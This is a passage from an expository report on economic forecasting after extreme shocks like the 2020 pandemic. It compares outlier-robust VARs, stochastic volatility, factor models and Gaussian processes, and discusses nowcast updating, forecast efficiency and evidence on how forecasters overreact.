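That is close to leaving April out, and Lenza and Primiceri estimated a very similar response of the economy to a rise in unemployment whether they rescaled the three months or dropped them. When they treated the months as ordinary data, the estimated responses became explosive. Neither rescaling nor dropping the months changes the starting value, since the forecast for June still applies the coefficients to the actual figures for May, April and March. Their own forecasts provide little evidence of whether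 that starting value was a good one, because they made the model follow the Blue Chip survey's path for unemployment, which already assumed a steady recovery.

A milder method caps the influence of large surprises. *Macroeconomic forecasting with outlier-robust VAR* (Kim, 2025) splits each surprise into a regular part and an outlier part, and penalises the outlier part so that the model uses it only when the surprise exceeds a threshold. Kim proves this is equivalent to Huber's robust regression, a standard method that squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. A surprise ten times the threshold gets a tenth of the normal weight. About 1% of the observations in Kim's monthly US data since 1959 exceeded their thresholds.

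Kim defines an outlier as a shock that carries over into later values, so the forecast again starts from the full extreme figure. The results are consistent with this. For forecasts made from March 2020 to June 2023, the robust VAR's RMSE one month ahead was within about 1% of an ordinary VAR's for all five series. Four months ahead, it was 25% lower for payroll employment growth but within 4% of the ordinary VAR's for the other four.

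Better coefficients can matter more at longer horizons because the forecast applies them repeatedly. In the GDP example, a ρ of 0.82 leaves 45% of a shock in the forecast after four periods, compared with less than 1% for a ρ of 0.3. Still, the robust VAR reduced the mean absolute error of the one-month forecast for payroll growth by 13%.

### Volatility that rises and falls back

Lenza and Primiceri had to tell their model when the pandemic began. Stochastic volatility models estimate the size of shocks from the data, month by month, and automatically give volatile months less weight when estimating the coefficients. In the usual version, the logarithm of volatility follows a random walk:

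log volatility now = log volatility last month + change

The best forecast of volatility is then its current level, which is a last-value forecast for the size of shocks. After April 2020, such a model forecasts that volatility will stay at its April level.

Carriero and colleagues add a multiplier for one-off outliers. It equals 1 in most months, but with a small probability it takes a value between 2 and 20. Its value in one month doesn't affect its value in the next. Their preferred model has a second multiplier, based on Student's t distribution, for smaller and more frequent outliers. The model estimates from the data which months are outliers and how extreme they are.

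For payroll growth, the usual model's estimate of volatility rose from below 10 in early 2020 to nearly 60 in April, and was still about 20 when estimated with data through September. The preferred model's total volatility rose even higher, to about 90, but the model treated most of the increase as a one-off outlier, and the lasting part peaked at about 12.

Payroll employment fell by about 15% in April 2020. With data up to that month, a VAR with constant volatility forecast growth of −136% at an annual rate for May, or a further fall of about 11% in one month. The model with ordinary stochastic volatility forecast −17.8%, and the preferred model, which adds outlier multipliers, forecast −20.1%. These are falls of about 1.5% and 1.7% in the month. Employment actually rose in May. Letting volatility vary over time removed most of the error, but both models that did this still forecast a further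 fall, and the outlier multipliers did not improve the starting estimate.

Carriero and colleagues tested a variant that changes the forecast's starting point. Both when estimating the model and when forecasting, it treats any observation more than five interquartile ranges from its series' median as missing and replaces it with an estimate based on the remaining data. If only one series has an extreme value, the other series still provide information about that month.

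The fixed cut-off is a weakness because it can treat measures of the same shock differently. Unemployment rose by a record amount in April 2020, but the unemployment rate did not cross the threshold, so the variant kept it as an ordinary figure and used it as a starting point for the forecast. Payroll growth did cross the threshold, so the variant discarded it.

Evidence from calmer years suggests that outlier multipliers do little to improve point forecasts. In tests on data from 1975 to 2017, the preferred model had nearly the same RMSE as a model with ordinary stochastic volatility. Its forecasts of the range of possible outcomes were better, by 2% to 6% one year ahead and by up to 15% for some series two years ahead.

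Kim later tested a version of the model with only the large, rare outliers, and the results were less favourable. The test used five series and forecasts made from March 2020 to June 2023. One month ahead, the model's RMSE was 39% lower than an ordinary VAR's for unemployment but 11% higher for payroll growth. Four months ahead, its RMSE for payroll growth was 2.35 times the VAR's. Kim repeated the test with the 16 series that Carriero and colleagues had used and found that the model improved forecasts of financial variables, but not necessarily of the wider economy.

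### Separating odd readings from a common collapse

Factor models can use another clue, which is whether many series moved together. Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2021), in *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity*, add Student-t outliers to a DFM with 29 US series. As the heavy-tail calculations showed, such a distribution can make the most extreme readings count least. Here the outliers are in the level of a series, as Hong (2026), in *How Should We Model Outliers in Nowcasting?*, writes the equation:

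growth of (series − outlier) = average + effect of the factors + noise

The model therefore forecasts a rebound in growth after a temporary fall. Suppose a strike cuts car sales by 20% for a month, and the model treats the whole fall as an outlier. The expected outlier for the next month is zero, so the model adds about 20 points to its growth forecast. This is equivalent to putting a weight of −1 on the part of the last growth rate that came from the outlier.

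The model automatically forecasts a rebound only when a movement is specific to one series. A fall shared by most series enters the common factors, which carry it into the next forecast. In spring 2020 most series fell together, and the model estimated a massive drop in aggregate activity, along with some purely temporary outliers in the sectors that lockdowns hit directly.

From 2000 to 2019, before the pandemic, the model's nowcasts of US GDP were more accurate than those of a basic DFM and of the New York Fed's model at the time. They also beat 80% of the individual forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's survey and matched the survey's median. Several features contributed to this accuracy, including a changing long-run growth rate, so these results don't show how much modelling outliers helped.

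The New York Fed's 2023 model, by Almuzara and colleagues, also allows for outliers, both in individual series and in the factors. It leaves the normal size of a shock unchanged in most months and multiplies it by a number between 2 and 5 in exceptional ones. This can make the model mostly ignore an extreme reading or follow it almost completely, depending on whether the multiplier applies to the noise in one series or to a factor. In the quiet series from the earlier example, P is 4, R is 1 and the gain is 0.80. If the model multiplies the noise in that series by 5, R becomes 25 and the gain drops to 0.14. If all of P comes from a new shock to the factor and the model multiplies that shock by 5, P becomes 100 and the gain rises to 0.99.

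The upper limit of 5 is low for the events of 2020. Carriero and colleagues allow multipliers of up to 20, and Lenza and Primiceri estimated a multiplier of 70 for April. A model with a limit this low has to account for the rest of an extreme movement in some other way, such as a lasting rise in volatility.

The model's COVID factor directly changes the forecast's starting value. With hindsight, the researchers switched this factor off after September 2020. Any part of the collapse and rebound that the model assigns to it therefore has zero weight in October and cannot carry over into the fourth-quarter forecast.

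In ordinary times, the new model's advantage appeared late in the forecasting period. From 2006 to 2019, its mean squared error two months before BEA's advance estimate, the earliest of the three dates tested, was 2.2, the same as the old model's. On the day before the release, it was 1.3, compared with 1.5 for the old model. These figures reflect the combined effect of all the changes to the model.

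Modeling outliers flexibly also has a drawback. New data can change which past readings the model treats as outliers, and this can move the nowcast even when the latest figures are in line with expectations. Revisions to the parameters and outliers accounted for about 6% to 7% of the nowcast's total movement in 2014–2019 and 19% in 2021–2022.

### Why a Gaussian process returns to the mean

The remedies so far are linear in one respect: once the coefficients are fixed, a starting value twice as far from the mean moves the forecast twice as far. A Gaussian process does not have this property. It is a method for estimating an unknown relationship by comparing the current inputs with those of past quarters. Hauzenberger, Marcellino and colleagues (2024), in *Nowcasting with Mixed Frequency Data Using Gaussian Processes*, use it to forecast US GDP growth from monthly indicators and the last four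 values of GDP growth. They measure how similar two quarters are with this formula:

similarity = ξ × exp(−½ × λ × squared distance between their inputs)

Here ξ sets how far the forecasts can range around the mean, and λ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The forecast is a weighted sum:

forecast = c₁ × similarity to quarter 1 + c₂ × similarity to quarter 2 + …

The model calculates the weights c₁, c₂ and so on from past growth, the similarities among past quarters and the amount of noise. If the current quarter's inputs are far from those of every past quarter, its similarity to each of them is close to zero, and so is the forecast. Hauzenberger and colleagues standardise the data before estimation, so a forecast of zero means average growth.

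With ξ = 1 and λ = 0.08, which is about the average their prior assumes for output growth, the similarities are as follows.

| Distance (standard deviations) | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.02 |

The Gaussian process adds up distances across inputs, so if 12 inputs are each 3 standard deviations away from their values in a past quarter, the similarity to that quarter is only 0.01. If an input reads 10 standard deviations, a linear model that moves its forecast by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation in the input would move it by 5 standard deviations, while the Gaussian process would hardly move it.

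A model that relies on similar past quarters starts its forecast conservatively after an unprecedented shock, because the extreme last value of GDP growth is one of its inputs and no past quarter resembles it. This effect weakens once the estimation data include the shock. The model then has a past quarter that resembles a new extreme one, and what happened in that quarter influences the forecast.

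Discounting an extreme observation can make a forecast better or worse. It helped in the financial crisis. The Gaussian process and the best linear model gave almost identical forecasts until output growth reached its low in the fourth quarter of 2008. The linear model then carried that low forward and overstated the fall in the first quarter of 2009, even in its end-of-quarter nowcast. The Gaussian process was almost exactly right because it responded less to the monthly data.

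The same sluggishness was a disadvantage in nowcasting the second quarter of 2020. In May, the April figures for unemployment and industrial production sharply lowered the linear model's nowcast. The Gaussian process's nowcast barely changed, although GDP was collapsing. Hauzenberger and colleagues conclude that this "lazy reaction" helps in forecasting the period after a shock but can make forecasts worse during it.

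They tested many versions of each model on the quarters from 1990 to mid-2023 and scored the whole range of outcomes that each version predicted. On average, the Gaussian processes had errors roughly 12% to 19% lower than linear models with otherwise similar features when forecasting GDP growth before the quarter began, but about 10% higher when nowcasting it at the end of the quarter. The tests used revised data but accounted for publication delays. These results support starting near the mean after an unusual reading and then updating the estimate with the new quarter's data.

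### A comparison on French GDP

Hong compared several outlier treatments within one factor model that forecasts quarterly French GDP growth from 27 series. The Student's t distribution produced many moderate outliers and almost no large ones. A multiplier between 2 and 10, similar to the one Carriero and colleagues use, produced large outliers but missed moderate ones. Hong's hybrid model uses both treatments.

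The next table shows each model's RMSE for 2005 to 2022 divided by that of a basic DFM, so values below 1 are improvements. The months refer to a forecast for July to September. Screening means treating extreme observations as missing.

| Month of forecast | Hybrid | Student's t | Large multiplier | Stochastic volatility only | Basic DFM with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1.046 | 1.206 | 1.899 | 1.328 | 1.040 |
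| May | 1.251 | 2.452 | 1.595 | 2.320 | 1.684 |
| June | 0.564 | 0.682 | 0.733 | 0.956 | 1.014 |
| July | 0.421 | 0.483 | 2.027 | 0.635 | 1.199 |
| August | 0.967 | 1.731 | 1.103 | 1.632 | 1.025 |
| September | 0.435 | 0.558 | 0.562 | 0.572 | 2.002 |

None of the alternatives beat the basic DFM in the two earliest months of estimates. The hybrid's error was 5% larger than the basic DFM's five months before the last month of the quarter, and 25% larger a month later. The hybrid had a large advantage in the last month before the quarter began, and by the last month of the quarter its error was less than half the basic DFM's.

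A likely reason is that the two earliest forecasts for each quarter were badly timed. Those for the second quarter of 2020 were made in January and February, before the data showed the collapse, so no treatment of outliers could help. Those for the third quarter were made in April and May, when the newest data showed the collapse, and a model that carried those figures forward would have started far too low.

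The hybrid's advantage almost disappears in August and returns in September, which suggests that a few pandemic quarters determine the results. Before the pandemic, the hybrid had no clear advantage over a model with stochastic volatility alone. Hong calls outlier models "crisis insurance", which fits the results for nowcasts better than those for the earliest forecasts.

Screening did badly, doubling the basic model's error in September because it removed readings that were extreme but correct. The Atlanta Fed avoided this problem in April 2020, when it stopped replacing such readings in GDPNow. Treating an extreme figure as missing can give a safer starting point for forecasting the next quarter, but in a nowcast of the current quarter it discards the best evidence of what is happening.

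Hong also found that adding data from the first wave of the pandemic changed the basic DFM's estimate of pre-pandemic GDP volatility by 42%, but the hybrid's by only 9%. The hybrid's early forecasts were still poor despite this more stable estimate.

### How wide the forecast range should be

After an extreme shock, forecasters also have to choose how wide a range to put around the starting estimate. Lenza and Primiceri accept dropping the pandemic months for estimating coefficients, but warn that for forecasting it "vastly underestimates uncertainty", because a model without those months assumes that shocks will return to normal size immediately. They instead assumed that s, the typical size of shocks relative to normal, would move about 20% closer to 1 each month. Starting from 20 in May 2020, s would then be about 16 in June, 9 in September and 5 in December. Dropping the data would in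 effect set s to 1 in June and make the range for that month's shocks about one-sixteenth as wide.

The 20% was an assumption, because data up to May could not show how quickly volatility would decline. Ordinary stochastic volatility assumes no decline and gave very wide forecast ranges in spring 2020. When Carriero and colleagues treated outliers as missing, the ranges were mostly much narrower, because the model left out the chance of further outliers. That model fitted the data far worse than ordinary stochastic volatility over the first year of the pandemic.

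The method in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (Becker, Krüger and Schienle, 2025) reacts much less to a single extreme year. It adds a margin on each side of the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of growth and inflation. For an 80% range, the margin is the size that 80% of past forecast errors did not exceed.

Suppose the last ten errors, ignoring sign, were 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0 points. The margin for an 80% range is the eighth smallest, 1.6. If an extreme year then replaces the error of 0.2 with one of 10, the margin rises only to 1.8, because the new error shifts the ranking by one place, however large it is. The RMSE rises from 1.2 to 3.4, so a range based on squared errors would become nearly three times as wide.

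Becker and colleagues found that their forecast ranges contained the outcome about as often as intended and performed at least as well as those from more complex time-series models. So reacting slowly to extreme errors did not hurt the forecasts much on average.

This does not contradict Lenza and Primiceri's warning, because they were forecasting monthly data in the middle of the pandemic, when another large shock was likely. Becker and colleagues forecast annual figures over a longer, mostly calmer period, and centred their ranges on forecasts that can include judgement about current events. A range that hardly widens is suitable if the turbulence will soon pass, but in June 2020 it would have been much too narrow for the following months.

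## Revising the first estimate as data arrive

A starting estimate stands only until the first figures for the quarter come out. At each release, a factor model then revises it by this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (released figure − model's prediction of it)

The term in brackets is the surprise. Almuzara and colleagues call it "news" and call the gain a "weight". A very bad figure leaves the estimate unchanged if the model predicted it, and a bad figure can raise the estimate if the model predicted a worse one. Suppose a model predicts that retail sales will rise by 1% and they rise by 3%. The surprise is 2 points, so with a gain of 0.4 the GDP nowcast goes up by 0.8 points. In the week ending 20 January 2023, retail sales and industrial production were below the New York Fed model's predictions, and the first-quarter nowcast fell.

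### Three releases from two starting points

Suppose GDP has just fallen at an annual rate of 30% and its long-run average growth is 2%. One forecaster starts the new quarter at the mean, 2%, and another at the last value, −30%. Three releases then arrive which, taken alone, imply growth of 8%, 14% and 11%. With a gain of 0.5, the estimates of the forecaster who started at the mean are:

2 + 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 5

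5 + 0.5 × (14 − 5) = 9.5

9.5 + 0.5 × (11 − 9.5) = 10.25

Those of the forecaster who started at the last value are:

−30 + 0.5 × (8 + 30) = −11

−11 + 0.5 × (14 + 11) = 1.5

1.5 + 0.5 × (11 − 1.5) = 6.25

The start at −30% leads to bigger revisions because the same release is a bigger surprise to someone who predicted another collapse. Each release halves the gap between the two estimates, from 32 points to 16, 8 and 4. In general:

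gap after n releases = starting gap × (1 − gain)ⁿ

The table repeats the exercise with a lower and a higher gain.

| Gain | Start (%) | After the first release | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | −30 | −22.4 | −15.1 | −9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | −30 | −11.0 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| 0.8 | −30 | 0.4 | 11.3 | 11.1 |

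With a gain of 0.8, the two forecasters' estimates are within about a point of each other after two releases, so the starting point hardly matters by then. With a gain of 0.2, the estimates take 15 releases to get that close, and the quarter may already be over.

A constant gain is a simplification. Growth in a given quarter is a fixed number, so each release reduces the uncertainty about it and the best gain falls. If the start and each release are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best gains for the first three releases are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the estimate is the average of the start and the releases so far. After three releases, the start still has a quarter of the weight, so the estimate is 8.75% when starting from the mean and 0.75% when starting from the last value.

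### A conservative start with a high gain

The weight on the last quarter depends on how well one quarter's growth predicts the next quarter's, while the gain on new data depends on how uncertain the current estimate is compared with the noise in the new figure. A forecaster can therefore start conservatively, with a low weight on the last quarter, and still respond strongly to data on the new quarter.

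After a large shock, there is usually good reason to give new data more weight. Suppose that in an ordinary quarter the error of the starting estimate and the noise in a release both have a variance of 4. The gain, which is the weight on the new data, is then 0.5. After a collapse, the next quarter is much harder to predict, and the variance of the starting error might be 400. Even if the noise variance also rises, to 100, the gain increases to 0.8. A forecaster who starts at the mean because they know little about the new quarter therefore has more reason to let the first good data move the estimate a long way.

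In the table, a forecast that starts at the mean reaches 11.3% after three releases with a gain of 0.8, but only 6.5% with a gain of 0.2. Similarly, in the third quarter of 2020, GDPNow and Hopp's LSTM for export volumes both started far from the last value. GDPNow then moved quickly with the data, while the LSTM hardly moved and missed most of the rebound.

### Whether a forecast should build gradually

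Hopp wanted early estimates to be conservative and to move towards a final figure as data come in. There is a well-known argument against this. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Nobody can predict the revisions of such a forecast. If a forecaster at 4% on Monday expects to be at 6% by Friday, the best estimate on Monday is already 6%. Today's efficient forecast is the average of the forecasts the forecaster might hold tomorrow, so the next revision is zero on average, whatever the last one was.

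Gradual adjustment breaks this rule. Suppose the data move the best estimate from 2% to 12% in one week and it stays there, but the forecaster closes only half the remaining gap each week. The published forecast goes to 7%, 9.5% and 10.75%. Each revision is half the previous one, so any reader who notices the pattern can improve on the forecast. If the forecaster overreacts instead, revisions tend to reverse each other.

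Nordhaus checked macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts for such patterns. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so one upward revision tended to be followed by another. The tests are unlikely to be fully independent, but such a one-sided result is hard to attribute to chance. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf derived the same standard, that adjustments to successive forecasts of one event should fluctuate randomly, and applied it to about 1,200 adjustments from 1978 to 1982.

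A test of this kind needs many quarters. In the New York Fed's reconstruction, the nowcast for the fourth quarter of 2008 was 2.7% on 10 October, partly because import prices had been lower than predicted. Every category of data then helped pull it down, and it ended at −2.6%. BEA's advance estimate was −3.8%. A model that adjusts too slowly could produce this path, but so could an efficient forecast receiving a run of bad news, and the economy was getting worse week by week. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) deals with the shortage of data by pooling forecasts of different events into one test. It also considers how to interpret revisions that tend to reverse.

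One reply to Nordhaus is that a stable estimate is easier to act on. A finance ministry can't rewrite its budget every week, and a nowcast that moves by 10 points and back again can hurt its publisher's reputation. These are real problems, but smoothing is a poor way to avoid them. In the example above, a reader who sees 7% can't tell that the forecaster's best estimate is 12%. Publishing less often, or with an honest range, would give the reader stability without hiding anything.

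The better reply is that the forecaster may not know how noisy the data are. Suppose true growth has a standard deviation of 10 points around the starting estimate. The errors in this quarter's releases have a standard deviation of either 5 or 30 points, and the forecaster considers both equally likely. Three releases then imply growth 20, 22 and 21 points above the starting estimate. The table shows how far the best estimate rises above its starting value.

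| What the forecaster knows | After the first release | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise is low | 16.0 | 18.7 | 19.4 |
| Noise may be low or high | 7.8 | 14.6 | 18.5 |

When the forecaster doesn't know how noisy the data are, the forecast changes gradually, because the first release could be a fluke until later releases agree with it. The forecast is still fully efficient, because after the first release the possible moves up and down balance on average. If the second release had been 15 points below the starting estimate, the forecaster would have concluded that the data were noisy and gone back almost to that estimate.

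Small early revisions are justified when the forecaster doubts the data, but the forecaster must be ready to revise faster once data releases agree. Such doubt doesn't justify a fixed rule of revising slowly.

### How much later data help

Almuzara and colleagues measured the accuracy of the 2023 New York Fed model at three dates before BEA's advance estimate. The table gives mean squared errors in the reconstruction.

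| Period | Two months before | One month before | Day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006:Q2 to 2019:Q4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2020:Q4 to 2023:Q1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 7.7 |

Before the pandemic, the typical error fell from about 1.5 percentage points to 1.2 and then 1.1 over the two months before the release, with most of the improvement in the first month. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the starting estimate. Two months before the release, the quarter is already about two-thirds over, and the bank makes its first nowcast about three months before that.

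Efficiency puts a constraint on these figures. The error at an early date equals the final error plus all the revisions in between. If the forecast is efficient, the revisions are uncorrelated with the final error, so the squares add up:

early mean squared error = final mean squared error + average squared total revision

More data can never make an efficient forecast worse on average. The pre-pandemic row is consistent with that, but in the later row the last month's revisions raised the error from 6.5 to 7.7.

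However, the sample has only ten quarters, and one of them accounts for 39% of the total squared error. For the first quarter of 2022, the final nowcast was 4.1% and BEA reported −1.4%. Without that quarter, the mean squared error of the final nowcasts would fall from 7.7 to 5.3. A forecaster who ignored all the data and predicted 2.3% in all ten quarters would have had a mean squared error of 8.4, only slightly worse than the model's 7.7. Data on the current quarter had clearly helped before the pandemic, but for more than two years afterwards they gave this model very little advantage over the mean.

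The nowcast also moved far more within each quarter. Almuzara and colleagues add up these movements, and the total averaged 26.5 points per quarter in 2021–2022, compared with 4.8 in 2017–2019. Movement on that scale should have greatly improved accuracy.

### Jobs data, surveys and weekly figures in 2020

Labour market data caused about 14% of the nowcast's movement in 2014–2019 and 18.5% in 2021–2022, but 41.5% over the whole of 2014–2022, including 2020. These figures imply that labour data caused more than half of the movement in 2020. Business surveys, usually the largest contributor, caused 16.2% over the whole period.

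The surveys, though, gave warning three weeks before the April jobs figures. Respondents report whether business is better or worse than last month, so surveys show a change of direction quickly but are poor at showing its size. The jobs figures do measure size, because they are counts of people, but the April drop was so far beyond the model's prediction that even a modest gain applied to the error produced an absurd estimate.

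The New York Fed's 2023 model uses no weekly series, so it leaves out new claims for unemployment benefits, which the US Labor Department publishes every Thursday. On 26 March 2020 the department reported more than 3 million claims for the previous week, over ten times the usual number. This clear warning of a collapse came six weeks before the April jobs figures. A week after the claims report, the reconstructed nowcast was still only slightly negative.

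Weekly claims data were much less useful for estimating the depth of the downturn than for showing the economy's direction. A model's gain on claims, which is how much it revises the forecast for a given surprise in claims, is estimated from past recessions. Weekly changes were tiny by comparison in those recessions, so the model has to extrapolate far beyond its data. In late March, a forecaster could reasonably have taken the direction from the weekly data, widened the forecast range, and waited for monthly figures before estimating the size of the fall.

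### How people weigh the last value

In a large experiment, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) found that human forecasters gave the most recent value too much weight (*Overreaction in Expectations*). The excess was larger for less persistent series and for longer horizons.

For the baseline experiment in the 2021 version of their paper, Afrouzi and colleagues recruited 207 people online to forecast a series generated by a first-order autoregression with a mean of zero and shocks with a standard deviation of 20. They randomly assigned each person to one of six levels of persistence. Participants saw 40 past values, then forecast the next two in each of 40 rounds, and earned more for accurate forecasts. The slope from a regression of their forecasts on the latest value is the weight w they put on that value in practice.

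The next table compares that weight with the true persistence, which is the best weight. The last two columns apply the error formula for a stationary series, with the mean forecast's error set to 1. They leave out random scatter in people's answers.

| True persistence | Participants' weight | Error with that weight | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
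| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.99 | | |

Participants adapted to the series, but not enough. When the values were pure noise, they still gave the last value a weight of 45% in their forecasts. They would have done better to forecast the mean every time when persistence was 0.2 or below, but giving the last value too much weight barely reduced their accuracy when persistence was 0.8 or above.

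Campbell and Mankiw's results suggested a persistence of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 for US output growth. If people treated GDP like the series in the experiment, they would give the last quarter a weight of about 0.65 to 0.8. With a weight of 0.7, a forecaster in July 2020 would have started the third-quarter forecast at −22%, compared with −8% for a weight of 0.3. The economists in the Philadelphia Fed's survey avoided giving the last quarter too much weight because they knew why GDP was falling, whereas the people in the experiment had only a list of numbers.

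Knowing some statistics did not help. The researchers repeated the test with 204 MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science and told half of them what type of process generated the data. Both halves made forecasts with the same bias.

Changing what people looked at reduced the excess weight they put on the last value, which was 0.15 in a regression that pools all the series. A red line on the chart at the true mean reduced it by 0.12, and making participants click on the value from ten rounds earlier removed it. Afrouzi and colleagues explain this by the effort of using older data. In their account, people judge the long-run average partly from the latest value because they already have it in mind. A forecaster who intends to start at the mean can therefore misjudge where it is and start too close to the last value. Calculating the average and drawing it on the chart is an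 easy remedy.

### Slow averages and jumpy individuals

Professional forecasters in surveys seem at first to have the opposite fault. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed a test of whether forecasts respond fully to news, and found evidence in US and international data that they do not. The test asks whether a revision predicts the error that remains after it:

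outcome − forecast = constant + β × latest revision

If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so the forecast moved too little, while a negative β means it moved too far. A consensus with gain G closes a fraction G of the distance to the outcome and leaves 1 − G of it, so β = (1 − G) ÷ G.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the test on 22 series of forecasts from two US surveys. β was positive in 17 series when they used the average forecast and negative in 14 when they used individual forecasts. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey, the estimates of β for real GDP growth over a year were 0.44 for the average forecast and −0.15 for individual forecasts. The estimate of 0.44 corresponds to a gain of about 0.7.

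The average forecast can adjust too slowly even when individuals overreact, because forecasters have different information. Suppose growth rises by 10 points and each forecaster gets a noisy reading of it. The correct gain is 0.4, but everyone overreacts and uses 0.6. A forecaster whose reading is 20 raises the forecast by 12 points instead of 8. Across many forecasters the noise cancels out, so the average reading is 10 and the consensus rises by only 6. The correct gain on the average reading is close to 1, but no forecaster could see that average. In this example β is 0.67 for the consensus and −0.33 for individuals. The gain of 0.6 is 50% larger than it should be, in line with the average overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues estimate.

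The evidence for GDP is weaker than this account suggests. Neither GDP estimate above is statistically significant at the 5% level, and individual forecasters in the other survey, Blue Chip, showed no overreaction on GDP. Individual forecasters underreacted when predicting unemployment and short-term interest rates. Random errors in recorded forecasts can also push the individual β below zero, although Bordalo and colleagues still found overreaction when they compared revisions and errors at different horizons.

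Timing explains some of the remaining conflict. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that after a shock to the whole economy, expectations underreact at first and overshoot later. They attribute this to dispersed information and a tendency to extrapolate too far. In this report's terms, the consensus has too low a gain on the early data and later puts too much weight on the last value. Signal strength and forecast horizon may matter too. In a model by Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025), people overreact more when signals are weak and when the horizon is long, and both conditions apply to a starting estimate after a shock.

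### Small updates and good first forecasts

Accurate forecasters tend to revise in small steps, which seems to support changing the first estimate gradually. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who gave probabilities for world events in a tournament from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters who made small, frequent updates had an average squared error of 0.29, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones.

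But people who made small updates did so mostly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecast and was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts with different step sizes. Cutting all updates by 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% made them 0.3% better. About 65% of participants would have gained from larger steps and 25% from smaller ones, so telling forecasters to take small steps would have made forecasts worse overall.

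An hour of training improved accuracy and made updates 12% smaller on average, although it did not tell anyone to favour small updates. It taught people to begin from base rates (the frequency of similar events in the past), combine conflicting sources and update on new information. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that starting from a base rate, which is equivalent to the mean forecast, may have led people to give new evidence less weight.

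The researchers caution that their results may not carry over to settings where large shifts are common. A good first forecast of a political event may need only small corrections, but GDPNow's sensible first estimate for the third quarter of 2020 was 21 points too low and needed large revisions to get close to the outcome.

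## When the last observation is the better starting point

Starting near the mean works only if the mean has stayed the same. If it has moved, every new forecast starts in the wrong place, and the incoming data have to correct the same error each time. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry consider such level shifts, which they call location shifts, the main reason economic forecasts fail badly. Leaving a relevant variable out of a model makes its forecasts less precise, but in a stable world the errors still average zero. After a location shift, the forecasts are on average too high or too low.

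In a first-order autoregression, the size of that error is easy to calculate. Suppose the mean moves from μ to μ*, but the model still forecasts μ + ρ × (last value − μ). Once the series has settled around the new mean, the forecasts miss on average by:

average miss = (1 − ρ) × (μ* − μ)

With ρ = 0.3 and an upward shift of 6 points, the forecasts are 4.2 points too low on average until someone re-estimates the mean. With ρ = 0.9, they are only 0.6 points too low because the model's forecasts stay close to the last value.

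### A lasting shift and a one-period spike

A hypothetical series has been at 2 for years and then jumps to 8. In one case it stays at 8, and in the other it returns to 2 after one period. The table shows the outcome minus the forecast in five successive periods.

| Outcomes | Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | Old mean | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | Last value | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
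| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | Average of the last two values | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Old mean | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Last value | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Average of the last two values | 6 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

All the forecasts miss the jump itself. If the jump lasts, the last-value forecaster is wrong once, while the mean forecaster is wrong every period. If it is only a spike, the last-value forecaster is wrong twice, the second time in the opposite direction, as in the third quarter of 2020.

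When the first 8 arrives, the forecaster doesn't know whether it is a lasting shift or a spike. Staying with the old mean for the next four periods leads to four more misses if the shift lasts, while restarting from the last value leads to one more if it was a spike. The expected number of additional misses is equal when the chance of a lasting shift is 20%, so restarting can be the better choice even if the shock is probably temporary.

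That calculation assumes that the mean forecaster never updates the mean. A forecaster who waits for one more reading, and restarts from 8 if that reading is also 8, makes only one extra miss if the change lasts. The break-even chance is then 50%. Clements and Hendry's argument therefore applies most strongly to models that keep using an old mean, and less to forecasters who check their recent errors.

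Real series are also noisy, and a restarted forecast carries the noise of the last observation into the next period. If the noise is independent with variance σ² and the mean has shifted by δ, the mean squared errors after the shift are:

old mean: δ² + σ²

last value: 2σ²

average of the last m values, all from after the shift: (1 + 1/m) × σ²

The last value beats the old mean if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. With a shift of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the RMSE is 6.3 points for the old mean, 2.8 for the last value and 2.2 for an average of four values. With no shift, the old mean's RMSE is 2.0 and the last value's is still 2.8, so using the last value protects against a shift but makes errors about 40% larger in calm times. In *Robust approaches to forecasting*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015) analyse this trade-off for a wider class of methods, with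 one-off impulses and measurement errors as well as lasting shifts.

### Putting a model back on track

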